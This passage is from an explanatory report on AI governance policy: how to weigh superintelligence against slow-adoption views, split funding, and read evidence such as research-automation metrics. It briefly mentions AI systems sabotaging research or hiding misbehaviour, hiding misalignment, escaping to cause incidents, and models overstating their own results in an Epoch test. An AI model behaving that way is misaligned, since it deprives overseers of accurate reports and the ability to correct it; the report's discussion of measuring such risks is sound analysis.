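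Exact figures also give a false impression of knowledge. Small technical choices can change the results of even well-developed models. Cai notes that calculating in ten-year steps instead of one-year steps raised the best carbon tax in a leading climate model by up to about half. In the AI table, the figure of 45 for the no-regret package with superintelligence is especially doubtful, because the AI Futures Project thinks audits and monitoring would do little against a superintelligence. If the true figure is 60, the range of probabilities in which the package has the lowest expected harm shrinks to between 33 and 47 percent. If it is above 69, the package never has the lowest expected harm. Instead of defending one set of numbers, an analyst can report how far each figure would have to move to change the choice.

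Finally, the table adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. Restriction may mostly hurt small companies and countries that have no frontier developer, while an uncontrollable system could hurt people who have never used AI. Suppose half of every harm in the first table falls on the country making the decision, except that only 10 of the 60 units of harm from restriction do. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens would then restrict at any probability above 12.5 percent, instead of 58 percent, because most of the harm from a mistaken restriction would fall on foreigners.

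Lempert and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each strategy on several measures, including one for rich countries alone and one that covered the whole world and its environment. An AI policy analyst could make a separate table for each group a policy affects. If a policy looks good only in the adopting government's table, other countries have a reason to resist it, and their resistance would make it harder to enforce.

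## Dividing money and people across the two views

A funder can support both views at once, unlike a legislature voting on a ban, but being able to split the money is not a reason to do so. Suppose a funder thinks superintelligence is 40 percent likely, believes that preparation matters equally in both futures, and finds that each dollar achieves as much as the one before. A dollar spent on the general-purpose-technology view then has a 60 percent chance of mattering, compared with 40 percent for a dollar spent on the superintelligence view. The whole budget should therefore go to the general-purpose-technology view, and splitting it to be safe would move money to a less valuable use.

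Investors diversify partly because they fear ruin. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, pointed out that philanthropists don't have the same reason to fear failure. A foundation whose grants achieve nothing has missed a chance to do good, but it doesn't go bankrupt. Philanthropists therefore need another reason to diversify.

### Reasons to spread a budget

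The most common justification for dividing money is diminishing returns. Early grants in an area go to its best projects, and later ones go to weaker projects. Karnofsky guessed that in areas such as AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If an equal share produces 5 units of good in the best area and 1 in each of the rest, spreading the money produces 14 units, while putting all of it into the best area produces 10. On these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good only if the best area is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

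Some kinds of work are also worth little without each other. Auditors can find flaws in shared software, but someone has to repair them. If finding a flaw costs 1 unit and repairing it costs 3, a budget of 100 is enough to fix 25 flaws when auditors get 25 and maintainers get 75, but none if either group gets everything. Dafoe gives an example from AI governance, where better technical means of verifying what developers are doing could make international agreements easier to reach. He adds that other kinds of work can replace each other. If governments reduce the competition between developers, safety researchers have an easier job, and progress in safety research likewise makes the governments' job easier. In that case a funder should pay for whichever is cheaper.

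Contributors may also disagree. If a pooled fund gives everything to the majority's view, the minority can withdraw their money. Karnofsky made a more principled version of this argument. He imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would end up rich. They might agree that whoever became rich should also support the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would then do about half as much good by their own standards, while the others would gain far more.

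### A budget of 100

A small calculation shows how much the split depends on each assumption. Leave aside no-regret work, which helps in either case, and take 100 units of money that will help under only one view. Let *x* be the amount spent on the superintelligence view, *p* the probability that this view is right, *s* its stakes relative to the other view, and *v* the value that a given amount of spending produces. The funder should:

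Choose the *x* with the largest value of *p* × *s* × *v*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × *v*(100 − *x*)

At the best split, the last unit spent on each side adds the same expected value. If value grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good, this happens when:

*x* / (100 − *x*) = [*p* × *s* / (1 − *p*)]<sup>2</sup>

If the superintelligence view has a probability of 40 percent and the stakes are equal, the fraction in brackets is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and its square is 4/9. The superintelligence view therefore gets 4 of every 13 units, or about 31 of the 100. If its stakes are three times as large, the fraction is 2, its square is 4, and it gets 80. With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, the formula is the same without the square. The table also includes Karnofsky's guess, assuming it holds at every level of spending.

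| How value grows with spending | Superintelligence share, equal stakes | Superintelligence share, triple stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns | 0 | 100 |
| Square root | 31 | 80 |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 36 | 73 |
| Logarithmic | 40 | 67 |

The best share of money to give a view equals the probability that the view is right only if returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal under both views. A funder who gives 40 percent of the money to a view because it is 40 percent likely assumes both, perhaps without noticing.

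Moderate errors in the split reduce expected value only slightly. With square-root returns, an even split achieves 98 percent of the best possible expected value if the stakes are equal, and 95 percent if they are triple. Giving everything to the general-purpose-technology view when the stakes are equal achieves 83 percent. A board probably has better uses for a month than debating whether the right share is 40 or 50 percent.

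If the stakes are far higher under one view, that view still gets nearly all the resources, despite diminishing returns. If superintelligence matters a thousand times as much, the general-purpose technology view gets only about 0.15 of the 100 units, even with logarithmic returns.

The curves are also unrealistic for very small amounts, because they make the first dollar the most valuable, while a programme needs a minimum size to do anything. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time specialist in each area, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback. If 31 percent of a small budget would pay for only half a specialist, the funder should probably choose one view and leave the other to somebody else.

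### When one view has an earlier deadline

The period in which money is useful also differs between the two views. Suppose that superintelligence, if it comes, will arrive in five years and that money spent preparing for it afterwards is worthless, while money spent preparing for slow adoption is useful for ten years. The funder keeps the split at 31 and 69 and spreads each amount evenly over its useful years, since projects also become weaker when a funder tries to spend too much at once. In the first five years, the funder spends 31 units on the superintelligence view and about 35 on the other. Although the superintelligence view has less than a third of the total budget, it gets almost half of the early spending and nothing after that. With triple stakes, it gets 80 of the first 90 units.

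Uncertainty about the deadline weakens this effect but does not remove it. Suppose money spent in the second five years has an even chance of arriving in time. With square-root returns in each period, the best plan is to spend four times as much in the first period as in the second, or about 25 of the 31 units in the first and 6 in the second. If superintelligence has not arrived after five years, the funder will also have learned something about the probability and can reconsider the whole split.

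But money can't always be spent well quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains why the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, is speeding up its grants in a different field. The foundation expects other donors to give much more later, and organisations need time to hire, plan and expand before they can use that money. It acknowledges that the later money may never come. The same reasoning applies to AI governance, but less so when time is short. Training new researchers is an excellent investment over ten years but a poor one over two, so a funder who expects superintelligence very soon should mostly pay for people who already have the skills.

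Preparing for AI as a general-purpose technology also requires early spending. Inspectors need training before hospitals depend on AI, and standards bodies take years to agree on standards. The calculation spreads this spending evenly over time, but a funder who wanted competent regulators in 2035 might have to start paying for them now.

### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving has written more than any other large funder about dividing money between disputed outlooks. Its approach, which it calls worldview diversification, is to give each of several plausible outlooks a share of resources instead of putting everything into whichever has the highest expected value. Its largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

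Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, moral values or methods. On his figures, campaigns to free hens from cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria prevention if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and no good if chickens don't matter. He thought a funder unsure about such questions should put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. This would also leave the funder with experienced staff in several areas, so it could expand quickly in one if it changed its mind.

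In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected at least half of the money to go to buckets concerned with the long-term future and about 10 percent to "straightforward charity". It left open whether to treat worldviews as separate agents who bargain with each other or as beliefs with probabilities. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current account, is closer to the first approach. It says that many worldviews have no common scale of value, so the foundation generally gives each a share of the money based on how credible it seems overall, and accepts that the result will not be the best by any single standard.

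This argument is weaker for the two views of AI than for chickens and people. Two officials can want the same future for humanity and still disagree about whether automated research will lead to an intelligence explosion. That disagreement is about facts, so it suits the approach based on probabilities, and the case for a split has to rest on diminishing returns or complementary work. Supporters of the two views also differ on some values, such as how much weight to give to people who may live centuries from now. They disagree about method too, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject using extinction probabilities in public policy. A funder who splits a budget because of differences over values or method should say so, because evidence about AI progress would not resolve them.

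Giving each cause the same amount every year also leads a funder to value the causes inconsistently, as Sempere (2023) showed in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose a foundation gives 50 units a year to each view of AI. In the first year, the superintelligence programme has to turn away excellent projects while the other programme funds mediocre ones. In the second year, the reverse happens. If the programmes had lent each other 10 units, each might have gained 6 units of good in its strong year and lost 2 in its weak one, leaving both 4 units better off by their own standards.

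Sempere considers letting worldviews trade money, but regards this as a hack. He would rather have funders estimate how much they value results in one area relative to another, then stick to those values. He admits that such estimates are not yet possible, and that they are especially crude for speculative work on the long-term future. Until they improve, trade is the better remedy. Open Philanthropy had already suggested in 2018 that worldviews might make deals to get more capital when they had unusually good uses for it. The objection is strong against rigid annual budgets, but it does not weaken the case for supporting both views.

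### What Coefficient's AI grants show

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a "diversified approach to AI giving" that doesn't rely on a single theory of how to make AI go well. The foundation tries to support work that seems good across many possible futures. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and it has started building a team to prepare for very capable AI arriving soon. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, but that continued fast progress now looks like the default to him.

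Berger attributes the tripling of the foundation's grants mostly to higher returns, rather than to greater confidence in superintelligence. More capable models had made safety experiments more productive, so the main obstacles were now a lack of money and people rather than a lack of useful research approaches. In the budget example, this is a change in *v*, and it would justify more spending even if *p* had stayed the same. Outsiders who infer a funder's beliefs from its grants will often mistake a change in *v* for a change in *p*.

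Grants for AI governance cover many kinds of work but a narrower range of concerns. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered law, policy, technical governance, international coordination and strategy, with grants typically between $200,000 and $2 million a year. All of this work was meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so a union that wanted to study how hospitals redesign jobs would have had trouble qualifying. According to the grants database Granted AI, the foundation then shifted staff time from this call to finding important gaps itself.

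The foundation's global health and wellbeing programme issued a separate funding call. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient expected to spend $10 million to $30 million on research, policy and other work to make AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The call did not focus on building new AI tools for particular diseases. Mousa, the programme officer who announced it, wrote that global health philanthropy had usually assumed the future would resemble the past. The call is closer to the concerns of the general-purpose-technology view, although it is still premised on AI transforming the world.

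These sums cover different periods and purposes, so their ratio does not measure how the foundation weighs the two views. But a funder can diversify across causes, methods and timelines and still give little to the institutions that matter most if AI spreads slowly. To check for this, the funder would have to label its AI grants by the view under which they would be useful, and these documents contain no such breakdown.

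### A balanced field of specialists

A field can be diversified even if each of its organisations commits to one view. For example, if four organisations based their work on the superintelligence view and nine of the same size based theirs on the general-purpose-technology view, the field would match the 31–69 split. Each organisation could hire experts, develop a reputation and pursue one strategy consistently. Coefficient Giving writes in its account of worldview diversification that smaller donors, and those with strong convictions, may do well to concentrate on one area.

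A funder should therefore look at the field's total spending before deciding how to divide its own. Suppose other donors already spend 60 units on the superintelligence view and nothing on the general-purpose-technology view, and a new funder has 40 to give. The best split of the combined 100 is still 31 for superintelligence and 69 for general-purpose technology, so the new funder should give all 40 to the general-purpose-technology view, even though it shares the 40 percent credence in superintelligence.

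Dividing money and people across the two views works only if funders know what the others are doing. Two funders who notice the same gap may both rush to fill it, or each may leave it to the other. It would help if funders published their budgets and plans in advance, and if someone with no stake in the result occasionally counted the field's spending.

Having many organisations also does little good if they all depend on one funder. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a discussion of global health giving, shares the charity writer Jack Lewars's worry that one mistake in a dominant funder's reasoning can spread through the whole system. Coefficient Giving says it wants global health to depend less on any single funder, itself included. AI governance specialists who know that one foundation pays most of their salaries may likewise adjust their views to suit it, which would make the field less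 balanced than a list of its organisations suggests.

If a field pays one group to campaign for a ban on open-weight releases and another to campaign against it, much of the spending may cancel out. Both groups could do better by moving some of their campaign money to something they agree on, such as incident reporting. Research on both sides is still worth funding, since legislators will need it.

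People are harder to divide than money. A lawyer who has spent ten years on medical devices can't spend every other month verifying chip exports, so a field should usually assign people to work they already do well. The field may also run short of people before it runs short of funds. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers' time is scarce, and it competes for staff with AI companies that can pay millions of dollars a year. Helping to start a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than giving more money to an existing one, though Berger thinks it can bring larger benefits later.

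### Paying for answers or for people

Once a funder has divided its budget, it has to decide what to buy. In Dafoe's asset-decision model of how research influences later decisions, research can produce assets other than written answers, such as a shared understanding of the risks and advisers with the connections to be heard.

On what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers. This suits a problem like developing a Covid-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what a successful result would be. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from researchers learning about the subject, meeting each other, gaining authority and training newcomers. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written product. He thought the product mattered more in technical AI safety, but still accounted for less than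 half of the value.

Dafoe thought that funding good research might still be the best way to build a field, because people become experts by trying to answer real questions. So the estimate doesn't mean that 80 percent of the money should go to fellowships and conferences. Governments do something similar when they award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending partly by the skilled workforce it creates.

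The 80 percent figure is only Dafoe's judgement from 2020, when he was running a research centre that trained people for the field. He also said that the product model becomes more appropriate as problems become clearer and more urgent, and some of them since have. California needs a definition of a critical safety incident that would cover a break-in by an escaped AI system, and a well-drafted paragraph could help its legislators more than another cohort of fellows. An agreement between the United States and China on limiting automated research is still so undefined that money is probably better spent on experienced people.

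Dafoe's main historical example, the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, was also a problem that nobody could define in advance. Years earlier, a novel by H. G. Wells had helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would need such control to avoid an arms race. But the outcome also depended on disputes over Eastern Europe, espionage and the rules of the new United Nations. General Groves, who controlled most of the information about the bomb, persuaded American decision-makers that their monopoly would last much longer than it did. Dafoe concluded that any detailed plan for controlling AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, though its writers would learn a great deal.

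The example only partly supports his case for expertise. The Americans had excellent experts and a serious plan, but the experts had too little influence over Groves and Baruch, and the attempt failed. A funder who takes the example seriously should pay for trusted access to decision-makers as well as knowledge, which Dafoe also recommends. But this is a single case, and the Soviet Union might have refused even a well-presented plan.

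Some evidence suggests that field-building produces people who go on to important jobs. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists scholarships, career advice and support for GovAI, the centre Dafoe founded, among its field-building grants. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe named several people who had passed through GovAI, including Jade Leung, by then chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Coefficient's first grant to the training programme now called MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project for students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

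These are impressive results, but Dafoe and Coefficient chose the successes with hindsight. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and people that capable might have entered the field without it. A funder could learn more by comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of fellows who narrowly got one.

### The Metropolis and its risks

Dafoe wanted the field to become a Metropolis, closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated Island. An Island has advantages if the superintelligence view is right and time is short. Its members share a vocabulary and a sense of urgency, and they don't have to explain themselves to newcomers. But they may miss harms that people can't see by studying only the technology. Dafoe's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is the railway, which some historians think increased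 the advantage of the side that mobilised first and made mobilisation hard to reverse. Nobody could have foreseen these effects by studying locomotives without also understanding military planning.

The Metropolis can grow until it has no distinct purpose, because almost any work on AI and society could count as part of it, including work that universities and companies would have paid for anyway. Field-building goals are also so vague that they are hard to fail. A funder can say that a conference built connections whatever happened afterwards. Funders could remedy this by applying the asset-decision model strictly. Each applicant would name a decision somebody may have to make, the asset that would improve it, who would use the asset, and roughly when. A railway historian who can explain how military timetables limit diplomats would pass this test, but someone proposing a general survey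 of attitudes to AI might not.

Another test, drawn from Dafoe's interview, is whether the effort would change anything. Dafoe, by then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued that history is not simply the sum of what people try to do, because social systems sometimes cancel out their efforts. Japan's rulers suppressed firearms for about two centuries, but competition between states made the policy unsustainable once American warships arrived in 1853. By this reasoning, a grant that persuades one company to give up a profitable but risky use of AI may achieve little, because a rival can take over the business. A rule that binds all the competing companies is more likely to last.

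Markets can also make a grant redundant. Companies can't sell assistants that ignore instructions, so they would pay for a good deal of alignment research without grants. Researchers motivated by safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe suggested that without them, the market might have produced comparable techniques perhaps two years later. He still considers alignment research a very good investment, but would favour problems that companies will not solve in time, such as systems that hide their misalignment. Two years could be decisive in a fast transition but hardly matter in a slow one, so whether a grant is redundant may depend on which view is right.

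The test also applies to the general-purpose-technology view. Employers have good reasons to pay for training that makes their own staff more productive, and software companies will fix errors that lose them customers. Fewer companies will pay to maintain code that everyone uses, as PHP's small security team discovered, or to publish failures that embarrass them. A philanthropic budget for slow adoption should go mainly to work that companies are less likely to fund.

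The views also call for different kinds of expertise. Dafoe left GovAI for DeepMind because he thought he could advise its leaders better from inside the company, and he believes that a few people "in the room" often matter a great deal at critical moments. Under the superintelligence view, only a dozen groups may make the critical decisions, and a funder can try to ensure that each has a competent adviser whom the others trust. Under the general-purpose-technology view, thousands of groups make the decisions that matter, and nobody can provide an adviser for every hospital manager. Funders will usually achieve more under that view by paying for courses, professional standards and inspectors, which can improve many ordinary decisions at once.

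## Evidence that would show which view is right

In the budget examples, the funder gave superintelligence a 40 percent chance. The funder should revise that figure as evidence arrives, but most news about AI should barely change it, because supporters of both views expected those developments.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is an observation that is more likely under one view than under the other. To use one, an analyst multiplies the odds of the superintelligence view by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

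New odds = old odds × P(observation, if the superintelligence view is right) / P(observation, if the general-purpose-technology view is right)

A 40 percent credence in the superintelligence view means odds of 2 to 3. If an observation is three times as likely under that view as under the general-purpose technology view, the odds become 2 to 1 and the credence rises to 67 percent. If the observation is equally likely under both views, the credence stays at 40 percent, however impressive the observation is. For example, both camps forecast that AI systems would saturate benchmarks, scoring so highly that the tests no longer separate good systems from better ones, so saturation doesn't favor either view.

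The absence of an expected event is also evidence. Suppose an event had a 60 percent chance of happening by a certain date under the superintelligence view and a 20 percent chance under the other. The chance of it not happening by then was therefore 40 percent under the first view and 80 percent under the second. If the date passes without the event, a 40 percent credence in the superintelligence view should fall to 25 percent. An analyst who doesn't write down the date and the likelihoods in advance will probably count the expected events that happened and forget the ones that didn't.

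Several reports of the same fact should count as one piece of evidence. If someone starts with 40 percent credence in the superintelligence view, two independent observations that are each three times as likely under that view as under the general-purpose technology view would raise it to 86 percent. Two articles about the same company announcement, if it were equally strong evidence, would raise it only to 67 percent, because the second article repeats the same evidence.

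Good indicators are scarce because the two camps agree about so much of the near future. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to the joint statement in Asterisk, and the participants said they were working together on metrics to distinguish the two futures.

The newsletter Second Thoughts wrote that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* objected in the comments that this would mean nobody could learn anything beforehand about which view was right, and the newsletter's author softened the sentence. Lifland expects plenty of evidence before strong AGI but none that obviously settles the question, and he worries that people therefore won't change their minds. If he is right, analysts will have to combine several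 modest indicators instead of waiting for a decisive one.

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement among forecasters to three disputes: whether present methods can produce artificial general intelligence (capability), how quickly such AI would change the economy (diffusion), and how quickly AI would improve once it could do human-level work (takeoff).

### Capability

Some researchers expect that more computing power and data, with modest technical improvements, will be enough to reach superintelligence. Others expect a plateau, either because current systems need a few specific innovations or because they lack something fundamental, such as an understanding of cause and effect. A strong version of this second view is that current systems also couldn't invent the methods that would replace them. If so, using current systems to automate AI research would not lead to superintelligence.

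Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. In early 2026, the largest runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The useful test is whether models from the bigger runs do well on unfamiliar problems that involve causal reasoning or many steps, since everyone already expects those runs to raise benchmark scores.

Readings of this kind go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues' table of indicators, written in early 2026, put the best models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of its hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

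The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's "time horizon" is how long a human professional would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that this horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. By July 2026, the best models often finished tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks long enough to test them properly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

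Wiblin gives four reasons for caution about the time horizon. The tasks are well-specified problems in software, security and machine learning, where automatic checks make training easy. Coding is only one part of AI research, and it takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it. The people in the comparison had never seen the code, and someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. Finally, a company can't replace its staff with a system that succeeds half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at that level always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

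Progress on longer, well-defined tasks would do little to show which view is right, because both allow AI capabilities to keep improving. A system that learned an unfamiliar job with little practice would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect such learning to require long real-world experience.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found an early sign of such learning. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. This favours the superintelligence view only slightly, because a board game has fixed rules and quick feedback. Similar learning in a hospital ward would be much stronger evidence.

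### Diffusion

Sarma and colleagues admit that new data may not settle the dispute over diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which could mean the barriers to adoption are low. The lack of a visible effect on the whole economy could mean the barriers are high, or that AI is early in a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before their output rises, as they did with electric motors.

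AI companies' revenue has grown fastest. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year as of June 2026, less than 0.2 percent of world output. Willison (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because, when customers buy access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share.

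A few months of revenue growth don't reliably predict the next few. Wiblin calculated that in the three months before his July episode, Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to multiply by 116 in a year. Growth from May to July, if it continued, would multiply it by about seven, which would still be extraordinary for a company of this size.

Wiblin also estimates that the technology industry will invest about $600 billion in AI in 2026. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since December 2025, although old chips normally get cheaper. These figures make it hard to argue that AI is useless, but they don't show which view is right, because investors also spent enormous sums on general-purpose technologies such as railways and electricity.

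Employment has changed much less. Derek Thompson noted that US unemployment was still low in May 2026, and Sarma and colleagues cite a study of the Danish labour market that found minimal effects through early 2024. Both findings fit the general-purpose-technology view, but they are weak evidence for it because the *AI 2027* signatories of the joint statement also expected people to be doing most jobs in early 2029. Sudden job losses across many occupations would be strong evidence against slow diffusion.

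AI adoption is deepest in software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 47 percent of developers used AI tools every day, and a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates half of Google's new code. Whether other office work follows depends partly on AI's ability to finish a job to the standard an employer expects.

Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but none of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An employer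 who has to find and fix the faulty fifth of a document may save little time. This difficulty supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why adoption is slow, but the 17-point rise suggests that this obstacle may not last for decades.

### Takeoff

Forecasters take three main positions on takeoff. Some expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect a feedback loop inside AI companies to compress years of progress into months or weeks. A third group expects scarce computing power, scarce data or diminishing returns to limit the pace, so that a decade or more could separate fully automated AI research from superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to the third group.

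Takeoff offers the best indicators because the two views predict different things about it before the outcome is settled. Under both views, AI could take over more and more research tasks. Progress should then accelerate sharply under the superintelligence view, while under the general-purpose technology view the tasks AI can't do should hold progress back. An analyst therefore has to measure both how much research AI does and how fast the field advances. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace.

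Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and independent researchers to track. The table shows seven of them. The third column and some of the weaknesses are inferences from their descriptions of the metrics.

| Metric | What to measure | Reading that would favour the superintelligence view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | Scores on tasks such as reproducing papers and choosing ideas to try | AI chooses ideas as well as it writes code | Tests are tidier than research, and answers leak into training data |
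| Controlled comparisons | Results from AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | AI alone does best on long, vague projects | Expensive, and participants' skills vary |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score | A large, lasting increase in the rate | Appears only after the research has succeeded |
| Researchers' time | Automatic records of how staff spend their days | Staff leave most experiments and planning to AI | Intrudes on privacy |
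| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research agendas, training runs and releases | AI makes most of these choices | Relies on what staff report |
| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | The share rises because AI replaces staff | Also rises when chips become dearer |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI sabotages research or hides misbehaviour | Little bearing on speed, though more incidents mean more need for oversight | Omits whatever nobody detects |

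They recommend reading the metrics together. For example, AI taking a larger part in important decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also increasing. Several of the metrics track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. A company should care about that gap under either view.

Computing efficiency is probably the most useful metric for telling the views apart. If companies automated most of their research and efficiency kept improving at the old rate, the bottlenecks would be real. If it improved several times faster, that would be strong evidence of the feedback loop. However, METR (2026) notes that faster progress becomes visible only once a model has the new capabilities, and that analysts must then separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power.

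The recent acceleration illustrates that problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024, according to Wiblin. But the acceleration began with the first reasoning models, well before AI did much of the companies' research, so a feedback loop can't have caused it, though one could be contributing now.

### What AI researchers would count as evidence

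For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers what would change their minds. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

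Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. The most common constraint was limited computing power, raised in 11 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can generate any number.

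Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, so a funder who consults only one group will get a predictable answer. Participants suggested that company researchers were more confident because they had seen earlier objections fail, but also because they had chosen to work there and had investors to impress. Academics said their culture rewards criticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

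The participants proposed fairly concrete milestones. One was waiting for METR's time horizon to reach 40 hours. Another wanted to see AI propose a new training method and show that it worked on a large model. A third suggested a system that could train a 7-billion-parameter model almost without help, even if unreliably. Others would look for a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, or for companies keeping their most advanced systems to themselves.

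Some of this is already out of date. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded instruction. That comes close to the third participant's milestone, although it did not involve training a model from scratch. The interviews also took place just before coding agents became much more reliable in late 2025, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds. A single researcher developed the themes. The sample was small and not random, so the study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each opinion.

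### Readings from 2026

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate.

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's October report on the company's securities filing. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe AI was even doubling the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). One reason is that people still have to review the code, a step The Decoder describes as the company's new bottleneck.

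A huge increase in code with a much smaller increase in research speed is what both camps expected before strong AGI. It also fits *AI 2027*, in which AI makes a fictional company's research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. But in that scenario the multiplier rises to 3 in January 2027 and 10 in June, so measurements of research speed in 2027 should separate the views better than any evidence so far.

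AI may also be getting better at research judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Results from independent tests are more mixed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and participants could measure their progress by timing the script.

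*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, which Epoch AI set in October. It measures whether models can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that they have never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' own reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

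The two tests are compatible. AI seems to speed up research a great deal when the goal is a number that a computer can check, and much less when someone has to think of a new approach. If the funder judged Anthropic's 26 percent result to be one and a half times as likely under the superintelligence view as under the other, its credence in the superintelligence view would rise from 40 to 50 percent. If it then judged Epoch AI's result to be two thirds as likely under the superintelligence view as under the other, its credence would return to 40 percent. Another funder could defend different ratios, but a large change in either direction would be hard to justify from these two results alone.

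### The joint forecasts after one year

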